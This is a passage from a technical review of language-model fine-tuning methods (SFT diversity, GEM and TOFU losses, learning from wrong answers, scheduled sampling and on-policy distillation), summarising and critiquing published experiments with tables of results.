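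| Training data per task | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four answers | 1.622 |
| Four prompts, one answer each, all distinct | 1.616 |
| Four prompts, one answer each, nearly the same | 1.630 |
| Four prompts, four answers each | 1.566 |

Their results don't support their conclusion that paraphrases help in this way only when they come with distinct answers. Four prompts with distinct answers lowered the loss by 0.075 compared with the single pair, and four prompts with near-duplicate answers lowered it by 0.061, which is 81% as much. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on showing the model different answers. The similarity between the model's answers and the held-out references was also slightly higher with the near-duplicates.

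The prompts for a task also differ in more than wording. One task is to count the ways to climb a staircase in steps of one or two. Its four prompts ask for a table of intermediate results, a solution in constant memory, a recursive function and a method based on matrix powers. Some of the benefit of training on all four may therefore come from more varied prompts, which would count toward $N$ instead of $K$ in the variance law.

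### Judging by accuracy

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested how the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt affect accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven increasingly large datasets of mathematics and programming problems, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses. The last dataset had about the same prompts as the one before it but nearly twice as many responses to each, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. They trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped improving, so insufficient training on the smaller dataset does not explain the difference.

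This result is better evidence for training on several responses per prompt than a drop in held-out loss, because it depends on the answers being correct. The responses came from a strong model and contained long written reasoning, which may explain why training on more responses helped here but not on Gold.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts average accuracy from the logarithms of the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt. The weights were 4.8 for prompts and 2.6 for responses, which they took as a sign that new prompts matter more. But they had rescaled both quantities by their spread across the seven datasets, so the weights don't show whether doubling the prompts helps more than doubling the responses. The close fit is also weak evidence, because the formula has three fitted numbers and there were only seven data points. Liu and colleagues still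 recommend adding responses once new prompts become hard to find.

The advantage of better SFT data shrank after reinforcement learning. Models trained on the fifth and seventh datasets differed in AIME 2024 accuracy by 6.6 points after SFT, but by only 1.6 points after reinforcement learning.

### How much diversity does SFT remove?

Many papers assume that ordinary SFT makes a model's answers more alike. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, before and after SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions with one demonstration each. They used Self-BLEU, which measures how much the words and phrases in several answers to the same prompt overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short writing tasks, the overlap rose in all six models, for example from 12.7 to 44.5 in Mistral-12B.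 On story continuations, it roughly doubled in five models but fell from 24.9 to 22.3 in the sixth, Qwen3-8B. That model had already received other training after pretraining, and it tried to reason step by step before continuing the story.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Diversity, scored as 100 minus Self-BLEU, fell only from 73.6 to 71.1 when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. The data and test prompts were different, but so was the starting point, because they put five worked examples in the base model's prompt, which already led it to answer in the expected manner. Without such examples, a base model's responses stray from the task in many ways, and some of the variety that SFT removes is unwanted text. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests, the quality of stories from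 Mistral-12B rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 as the stories' overlap increased.

A model can easily improve its overlap score by writing badly. One of the alternative losses that Klypa and Cherednichenko tried lowered Mistral-12B's overlap on the writing tasks to 2.9, far below the base model's, but quality fell to 2.0.

### Changing the loss

If collecting more references is too expensive, developers can change the loss so that it suppresses the alternatives less. Li and colleagues propose a method called GEM. Instead of lowering the score of each non-reference token by its probability $p_j$, as ordinary SFT does, GEM lowers it by

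$$q_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\beta}}$$

and raises the reference token's score by $1 - q_r$. With $\beta = 1$ this is ordinary SFT. Li and colleagues use $\beta = 0.7$, which makes small probabilities smaller. If the reference has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the other 0.01, the push on the alternative is about 0.0014 instead of 0.01. Training therefore eases off sooner and leaves unlikely alternatives nearly untouched.

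In the limit $\beta \to 0$, the update lowers only the most probable token, and it stops once the reference is the most probable. In the original prime-number example, the reference answer, 13, is already the most probable at 0.30, so nothing would change. The correct answers 11, 17 and 19 would keep their probability, but so would the wrong answer 15. GEM has no more information than SFT about which alternatives are good, and relies on pretraining having made most of them reasonable.

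Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with both losses. GEM made little difference to single answers but helped when the model had many attempts:

| Test | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, best of 32 answers | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval programming problems, single samples | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
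| GSM8K school mathematics, 16 samples | 88.8% | 91.1% |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 5 points in chat and 8 in programming, but the detailed results show gains of 3.1 and 7.0 points. GEM also reduced forgetting. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points during fine-tuning with GEM, compared with 1.5 points with ordinary SFT.

Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM has the same gradient as ordinary log-loss on a sharpened version of the model's distribution. The sharpening is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Developers then use the model without the sharpening, so its answers are more varied than the data. With unlimited data, this would also make rare mistakes more common. If 1% of people give a certain wrong answer and the rest give the right one, a model trained with GEM would give the wrong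 one 3.9% of the time.

This also suggests a stricter comparison, between GEM and ordinary SFT sampled at a higher temperature. Li and colleagues sampled from both models at a temperature of 0.6. If both had reached their ideal solutions, GEM at 0.6 would behave exactly like SFT at 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so raising SFT's temperature might produce some of the same gains without a new loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that SFT stops well before the ideal solution, so the two methods can differ. Li and colleagues add that a higher temperature makes nonsensical tokens more likely, whereas GEM protects only tokens that were already plausible under the pretrained model.

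Later tests of GEM gave mixed results. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared it with ordinary SFT and with their own loss, TOFU, which gives extra weight to reference tokens that the model assigns low probability. On the writing tasks, GEM and TOFU both reduced overlap considerably and lowered quality slightly. Klypa and Cherednichenko also fine-tuned three mathematics models on 100,000 worked solutions. The table shows the average success rate of single samples and pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two benchmarks.

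| Loss | Minerva, pass@k | Minerva, single | GSM8K, pass@k | GSM8K, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9% | 15.1% | 81.7% | 60.1% |
| GEM | 34.9% | 15.1% | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| TOFU | 38.6% | 14.7% | 88.0% | 46.8% |

On Minerva, a set of harder scientific problems, GEM again improved results over repeated attempts without making single attempts worse. On GSM8K it raised the single-sample rate and lowered pass@k in all three models, which contradicts the earlier gain on that benchmark. TOFU had the highest pass@k in every case, but it made this model's single answers on GSM8K 13 points less accurate. This trade-off makes sense for a developer who can check many answers automatically, but very little sense for a user who reads only one. It might also suit a model about to enter reinforcement learning, but Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test this.

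## Training experiments with wrong answers

Losses such as GEM keep some probability on alternatives to the reference, whether or not those alternatives are good. If the data also contained answers known to be wrong, training could treat 15 differently from 11. How much this would help depends on how badly ordinary SFT handles wrong answers and on how much a model can learn from them.

### Do wrong answers become more likely during SFT?

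In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on a dialogue dataset in which people had picked the better of two responses. They trained only on the preferred responses but also tracked the log-probability of the rejected ones. Both kinds became more likely, and the rejected responses were sometimes more likely than the preferred ones.

Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the rejected responses' likelihood to the log-loss, which they say has no direct penalty for tokens other than the reference. But the softmax does push those tokens' probabilities down. The more likely cause is the model's shared parameters, since the preferred and rejected responses are both conversational replies to the same prompt and training on one can make the other more likely. A rejected response in this dataset may also be acceptable and only slightly worse than the preferred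 one, in which case making it more likely does little harm.

Mathematics problems avoid the second difficulty. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems, and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. SFT on the correct solutions also made the wrong ones more likely, and left both with similar probabilities. It still raised the model's accuracy from 55.6% to 65.2%.

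Both results can be true because the log-probability of a long solution mostly reflects its wording. Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens, and only one of them is a mistake. As the model picks up the format, SFT raises the probability of each of the other 99 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85. It also halves the probability of the mistaken token, from 0.2 to 0.1. The log-probability of the whole solution rises by

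$$99 \log \frac{0.85}{0.80} + \log \frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 6.0 - 0.7 = 5.3$$

This exact text is now about 200 times as likely, although the model makes the mistake half as often when it reaches that point. The added probability moved over from solutions in other formats, many of which were also wrong. The tracking experiments therefore show that SFT separates right from wrong solutions poorly, but not that it makes mistakes more common.

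The rise may also be temporary, as it was in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. They argue that the upward pull from similar training examples weakens as the model learns the references, so the downward push on everything else comes to outweigh it. But both effects come from the same gradient, so a smaller gradient alone wouldn't change the balance between them. Perhaps the model learns the common style first, then learns what is specific to the preferred responses.

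A more direct way to test whether the missing negative signal matters is to add wrong solutions to the training and measure accuracy. Pang and colleagues did this with DPO, both alone and combined with the ordinary log-loss on the correct solution in each pair. The table shows the results after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% |
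| SFT on twice as many correct solutions | 66.9% |
| DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions | 61.8% |
| DPO on the same pairs, plus log-loss on the correct ones | 73.1% |

Adding a negative signal from wrong solutions to the log-loss gained 8 points, while doubling the number of correct solutions gained less than 2. DPO alone did worse than SFT, and the correct solutions became less likely during training. The negative signal helped here only alongside a term that kept the correct solutions probable.

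### Two adapters and a subtraction

Hamdan and Yuret's system, which scores each candidate answer by the difference between two log-probabilities, produced a larger gain. Its two copies of the model share one network and differ only in their adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One adapter learned the correct answers to 6,615 questions from ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for schools, and the other learned a randomly chosen wrong option for each. Hamdan and Yuret repeated the experiment with other models and with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best ending for a short description.

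| Model and test | Before training | SFT on correct answers | Difference of two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement came from very little data. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which took eight training updates, added nearly 15 points on ARC, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The adapter trained on correct answers was hardly needed, since subtracting the wrong-answer adapter's scores from the base model's worked about as well.

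Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model had already learned the science before this training. Wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't contain much of the information needed to answer the test questions. But a model trained to predict wrong answers predicts them more accurately if it can identify the right option and rule it out, so this training may teach it to use what it has already learned.

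The kind of wrong answer made a difference. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is table salt. Hamdan and Yuret compared three sources of wrong answers:

- another option for the same question, such as "salt water";
- a wrong answer to a different ARC question, such as "reduce the energy requirements";
- text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano".

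Near misses like "salt water" worked best. Even the unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66.3% for SFT alone, though it is unlikely to have taught the model anything about mistakes in science.

A likely explanation is that the subtraction removes a bias towards common phrases. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ has two parts:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \log p(a) + \log \frac{p(q \mid a)}{p(q)}$$

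A model's log-probability for an answer reflects both how common the answer is as text and how well it fits the question. Suppose the question is what a flower can become, and the model gives "a leaf" a log-probability of −3.0 and "a fruit" −3.4. It picks "a leaf", which is wrong. An adapter trained on unrelated text produces scores that depend little on the question and mainly reflect how common each answer is. If the adapter gives "a leaf" −2.5 and "a fruit" −3.5, subtracting its scores from the model's gives −0.5 and +0.1, so the system picks "a fruit".

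This correction could explain about 4 of the 15 points that separate the full system from SFT on ARC. The other 11 depended on wrong answers more closely related to the questions. The adapter might also have learned to recognise how test-writers phrase wrong options, but that would not explain why near misses helped more than wrong answers to other ARC questions, which have the same style. Style is a more serious concern for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and the adapter may have learned only to spot machine-written text.

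The experiment shows that wrong answers contain information that SFT on correct answers does not use. It provides less evidence about negative updates, since neither adapter received any, or about free-form answers, where a model has to avoid mistakes that nobody has listed.

### Imitating reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on long reasoning from an open DeepSeek-R1 dataset. They compared training on 19,000 responses with correct final answers to training on 19,000 with wrong ones, using the same prompts for both sets.

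| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without this training | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Trained on reasoning with correct answers | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained on reasoning with wrong answers | 41.7% | 34.0% |

The exact gains are uncertain because Yang and colleagues write that they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but the first row of their table shows the version already trained to follow instructions. If the text is right, that row isn't the model they started from. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of reasoning, where the wrong answers lowered scores by 5 to 11 points.

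Training on wrong solutions can help because most of their content may be right. In one example, a model has to add up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds 14 of them, from 105 to 196, but then works out 105 + 196 as 299 instead of 301 and gets a total of 2,093. To check this, it adds the numbers one by one and gets the correct total, 2,107, but later returns to the faulty sum. A student model that imitates this solution learns one bad addition, but also how to set up the problem, check a result and try a second method. The log-loss counts every token, so the good steps can easily outweigh the bad one.

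It is hard to tell how much of a typical wrong solution is sound. Yang and colleagues had two models judge the individual steps of wrong solutions from a smaller reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted steps containing 55% of the tokens, while a model trained to grade mathematical steps accepted 32%. Steps that both models accepted contained only 22% of the tokens.

These results are compatible with those of Hamdan and Yuret because the answers differ so much in length. "Salt water" is wrong as a whole, whereas a solution of several thousand tokens may contain only a few bad steps. Penalising every token of a long wrong solution can therefore also penalise many correct steps. When Yang and colleagues halved the penalty on steps that both judges had accepted, the average score on four mathematics and programming benchmarks rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%.

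In the same series of experiments, SFT on a model's own correct solutions lowered its average score from 66.1% to 64.6%, while most methods that also used the wrong solutions improved it. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that correct solutions alone are not enough. However, their settings imply that the SFT run made about 4,800 updates, compared with about 1,000 for the other methods, and its maximum learning rate was three times as high. Overtraining may therefore explain part of the decline.

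### Training only on mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested training without correct answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, sampling eight solutions per problem. One run updated the model only on its correct solutions. Another updated it only on its wrong solutions, making those less likely. The table shows success rates with one attempt and with 256.

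| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

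Training on mistakes alone improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, and it preserved the model's ability to find a solution when given many attempts. Training on correct solutions alone reduced that ability, as expected, because the update lowers the probability of every alternative to the sampled answer. The AIME results with 256 attempts are weaker evidence than they look, because the test has only 30 problems and the highest and lowest scores differ by only four.

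A reversed gradient can ruin a model when the data is fixed. One reason it worked here is that the model sampled the mistakes itself. Zhu and colleagues give two more reasons. First, the penalty on a token shrinks as the model becomes more certain of it. A common word with a probability of 0.99 gets a penalty of only about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Penalising an entire wrong solution therefore does little damage to ordinary grammar and mostly affects places where the model was undecided. Second, the updates stop once the model no longer gets the problem wrong.

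The method relies on abilities the model already has. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. After training on mistakes alone, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems on the first attempt, close to the original model's 94.5% with reasoning switched on. Training on correct solutions brought no improvement, apparently because it reinforced the way the model was already answering. Penalising that way of answering allowed a better one to emerge, but only because the model was already capable of it. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to mistakes when the model is strong to begin with.

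Negative-aware fine-tuning builds a penalty for mistakes into an ordinary log-loss. Suppose a share $r$ of the model's answers to a prompt is correct. The distribution of its answers before the update, $p_{\text{old}}$, is then a mixture of its correct answers $p_+$ and its wrong answers $p_-$:

$$p_{\text{old}} = r\,p_+ + (1 - r)\,p_-$$

The model being trained, $p_\theta$, takes the place of $p_+$. Solving for the other part gives

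$$p_- = \frac{p_{\text{old}} - r\,p_\theta}{1 - r}$$

Training raises the probability of correct samples under $p_\theta$ and of wrong samples under $p_-$. In the original prime-number example, $r$ is 0.75 and the model gives the wrong answer 15 with probability 0.25. The loss on a sampled 15 is $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$ before the update and falls to zero as the model stops answering 15, whereas the reversed log-loss has no lower bound. However, the developer needs to know $r$, which requires grading several samples per prompt.

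### Plausible mistakes

Hamdan and Yuret's results suggest that developers should look for mistakes that are hard to detect. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned the highest reward for a wrong final answer with convincing reasoning. They penalized broken formatting because the model could otherwise have failed simply by leaving out its answer. According to an automatic classification, the resulting solutions mostly contained false facts or misused theorems, while ordinary wrong samples mostly contained faulty logic.

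Di and colleagues then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with a model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. They started from three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
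| SFT on wrong reasoning | 43.3% | 36.4% | 26.8% |
| DPO with ordinary wrong samples | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| DPO with plausible wrong samples | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |

The published averages are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. With either divisor, training on plausible mistakes beat reinforcement learning by less than one point, so the average gain of 2.03% that Di and colleagues give in their abstract doesn't follow from their results. The larger Qwen model got worse on three of the seven benchmarks. This is weak evidence that models learn most from near misses, although it agrees with the ARC experiment.

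Training on ordinary wrong samples made all three models worse, although it had improved Llama-2 considerably in the GSM8K experiment. The three models had already learned from their mistakes during reinforcement learning, so they may have had little left to learn from obvious errors. Di and colleagues also used DPO without the additional log-loss on correct solutions, which had been decisive in Llama-2's improvement.

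SFT on wrong reasoning also lowered the average for all three models, whereas Yang and colleagues found large gains. Their model had probably been trained on little long reasoning before, so it could learn a lot even from DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts. A model that has already learned to reason from its own successes gains less from imitating failures and still picks up the mistakes.

### Negative updates at different stages of training

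The endpoint tests by Wang and colleagues help to explain why wrong answers have such different effects. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the log-loss on the responses that the finished model gives, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the positive or negative part of the training loss. At each saved stage of training, they computed

$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

A positive $\delta$ means a small step on that part of the loss would bring the model closer to its final responses. For example, if the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, −1), then $\delta = 2 - 1 = 1$. If the gradients are at right angles, $\delta$ is zero and the step makes no immediate difference to those responses.

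Wang and colleagues first tested a method for making a model forget certain information by training it only on unwanted responses. With this method, $\delta$ stayed positive throughout training. Negative updates alone can therefore steer a model in a consistent direction. This agrees with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose model improved without training on any correct solutions.

When PPO combined positive and negative updates, however, the negative part slightly outweighed the positive part, and the combined gradient was almost perpendicular to that of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$. If the negative part keeps the model exploring, as Wang and colleagues think, that would explain why Zhu and colleagues found more successes in 256 attempts when they gave more weight to mistakes. But $\delta$ measures only movement towards the final responses, which may not be the best ones, so a step away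 from them could lead to better or worse responses.

Wang and colleagues checked this for DPO by removing parts of the loss. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part began to oppose the final responses once the negative part had stopped doing so. The model's responses won fewer comparisons when training left out either the negative part early on or the positive part later. This suggests that the opposing updates helped the model, with each part keeping the other from going too far.

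Adjusting the balance between the positive and negative parts worked better than removing either one. Wang and colleagues gave the positive part of DPO more weight at the start and the negative part more weight at the end, and they varied the weight of the negative part in PPO and GRPO. In their tests, the adjusted versions scored higher than the standard ones on every model and task. Some of this advantage may come from having additional settings to tune for each task.

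## Training experiments on the model's own outputs

Many of the experiments with wrong answers also trained the model on text it had written, which ordinary SFT never does. Once the model's text departs from the reference, the reference no longer shows what should come next, a problem that teacher forcing avoids.

### Early remedies

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, does not solve this problem. Each reference token in the prefix has probability $\beta$ of being replaced by a token sampled from the model, and $\beta$ rises during training. The target at each position is still the reference token. If the reference is "13 is prime" and the model begins with "The", the next target is still "is", so the model learns to write "The is".

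Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year that the method has the wrong optimum, even with unlimited data. Suppose half the references to a prompt are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles", and $\beta$ is 1. The model samples its first word independently of the reference, so after "New" the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" the other half. The model with the lowest loss would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" in half of its answers. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites this objection as a reason to keep $\beta$ small, and uses 0.2. At that value the best model would still mix up the two cities in 10% of its answers.

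Ranzato and colleagues used sequence-level training, which replaces the target tokens with a score for the whole output, such as BLEU. The network wrote its own outputs and learned by reinforcement learning to raise their average score. They first trained it with the ordinary log-loss, then used reinforcement learning for only the last few words of each output and gradually extended it to the rest. Developers who run SFT before reinforcement learning today follow much the same order.

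Scheduled sampling never became common for large models. Cen and colleagues explain that switching between training and generation at every token leaves most of the hardware idle. They instead prepare prefixes that mix reference tokens with the model's own, in batches between rounds of training. Their second method also changes the training target. The model writes an answer, then receives the question, the reference answer and its own text so far, and picks the next token again. In one example, the model computed 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000. When given the reference, it replaced the second 4 with a 2, and this correction became the training target. The method resembles DAgger, except that the model takes the place of the expert. Both methods improved on ordinary SFT in summarisation and question answering.

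Newer designs still feed a model its own predictions during training. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains models that do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. A teacher-forced pass computes the model's own vectors, and a second pass uses them as inputs in place of the reference vectors.

### On-policy distillation

A stronger model can supply targets that fit whatever the student has written. As *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out, SFT on a teacher's responses is already a form of distillation, but one in which the teacher writes all the prefixes. On-policy distillation has the student write them:

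1. The student samples a response $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the response in one pass, and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token receives a reward, which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does:

$$r_t = \log P_T(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) - \log P_S(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

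4. A policy-gradient step makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

On average, these steps reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each prefix the student reaches:

$$\sum_v P_S(v) \log \frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

Distillation on the teacher's text usually reduces the forward KL divergence, which swaps $P_S$ and $P_T$ in this formula. The table compares the two divergences for the original prime-number example, with a teacher that rarely answers 15. The pushes in the table are averages over many samples.

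| Answer | Student | Teacher | Reward if sampled | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 15 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.22 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.51 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| 19 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | +0.10 | +0.13 |

With a good teacher, on-policy distillation therefore addresses all three limitations of SFT. It raises the probability of every correct answer, trains on the student's own prefixes, and explicitly penalises 15.

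The reverse push is weak for answers that the student hardly ever gives. If the student gave 19 a probability of 0.001 and the teacher still gave it 0.20, the forward push would be about +0.20 but the reverse push only about +0.006. Developers therefore usually run SFT on the teacher's responses first. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness for tokens that the student is almost certain to give. When the student samples a token, the push on that token's score is the reward times one minus the token's probability. If the student gives a token 99% and the teacher gives it 50%, the push is only −0.007, despite the strong disagreement. The paper proposes matching the two probabilities directly.

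Comparing the full distributions would avoid sampling noise, but it requires transferring and storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that several recent open models instead use only the teacher's probability for each sampled token.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. The token rewards thus show where the response went wrong, which a single grade for the whole response can't do, but they can miss an error that is predictable from the earlier text.

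### Accuracy and cost

The best-known results come from Qwen3, whose developers reported three stages of training for one of their smaller models:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

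Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70%. The lab estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. This would have taken 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's responses already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them.

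These ratios cover only the step from 60% to 70%. If the initial SFT is included, the savings are about 3.4 and 4.4 times, based on the published figures. The compute for SFT on 2 million prompts is also extrapolated from smaller runs, and the comparison with reinforcement learning leaves out the compute used to create the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled it into a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the trained model in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation was quick because reinforcement learning had already found the strategy that the copy had to learn.

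Distillation also works with little variety in the prompts. A student trained with 5,120 sampled responses to a single mathematics problem roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. SFT with one reference answer would have given the student only one response to that problem.

Other results are less favourable. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter student averaged 56.8% on nine tests with images after plain on-policy distillation, slightly below its 57.1% before distillation. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training large models, reports that distillation can shorten responses by more than half, which saves money when the model is in use, but does not reliably change accuracy.

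Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested a version in which the model acts as its own teacher and, in that role, receives extra information, such as the solution to a problem. This training made five reasoning models worse at long reasoning. This may be because a teacher given the solution doesn't need to hesitate or check, so it assigns low probability to steps that the student needs.

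Developers have also begun to use the method before fine-tuning. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from its training corpus for up to 512 tokens, and a teacher scores the continuations. This requires neither a reward model nor a way of checking answers.

### When the teacher continues the student's mistakes

A teacher model's predictions may be a poor guide on text that it would never have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias, because the teacher rather than the student is given unfamiliar prefixes. They compared two teachers, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, with a 4-billion-parameter student. The teachers consistently gave the tokens in the student's text lower probabilities than the student did. As responses got longer, the teachers' predictions after student text also drifted further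 from their predictions after their own text.

Neither observation shows that the teacher's feedback was bad. The average reward for a student's own tokens is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so it can't be positive, however good the teacher is. In the prime-number example it is −0.62, although the teacher is right about every answer. A teacher's predictions should also differ when the preceding texts differ. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that faulty text can make a teacher's predictions worse. In their experiments, strong models did worse when they were given a faulty draft.

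The proposed remedy lets the student make small errors but has the teacher take over before they accumulate. The student writes one reasoning step at a time, and the teacher computes the geometric mean of its probabilities for the step's tokens. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean is about 0.42. The step passes if the mean is above a threshold, which is lower where the teacher's predictions for how to continue are less certain. If the step fails, the software finds the step where the mean fell most sharply and removes everything from there on, and the teacher continues from that point.

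Each reference answer keeps the student model's faulty steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. The student then trains on these references with ordinary SFT. Across three student models, this improved average performance on reasoning tests by about 3%.

### Single tokens and full distributions

SFT may also reduce exposure bias without using any text generated by the student. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students on the teacher's prefixes and varied only the target. A soft target is the teacher's full distribution over the next token, and a hard target is one token sampled from it, as in SFT. Although the soft target contains more information, students trained on a weighted sum of the two losses did better than those trained on the soft loss alone.

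Exposure bias here is the train-test gap described earlier, calculated as the student's error on its own prefixes minus its error on the teacher's prefixes. Adding hard targets raised the student's error on the teacher's prefixes but lowered exposure bias by more, so its error on its own prefixes fell.

They distinguish between bridges, where the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and gardens, where several tokens will do, such as "great" or "excellent" in a friendly reply. Suppose a solution has ten bridges, and the teacher gives the right token a probability of 98% at each. A student that copies these probabilities gets at least one bridge wrong in 18% of solutions. If hard targets raise its confidence in the right token to 99%, the error rate falls to 10%. In a garden, the extra confidence would only make the student's writing less varied.

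To measure how much a position matters, they imagine a teacher that always writes a particular token there and otherwise behaves normally. The token's risk is the resulting rise in the student's average error, divided by how often the teacher reaches that position. They prove an upper bound on exposure bias that weights each difference between student and teacher by this risk.

Hard and soft targets have the same optimum with unlimited data, because the sampled tokens average out to the teacher's distribution. The benefit must therefore come from limited data or limited capacity, perhaps because the student becomes more confident than its teacher in tokens it has seen repeatedly. If so, sampling at a lower temperature from a student trained on soft targets might have part of the same effect. Versions that adapt the mixture to each position outperformed on-policy methods on reasoning and coding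 tests and reduced the resources needed for training by a factor of 9.7.

### Matching features instead of tokens

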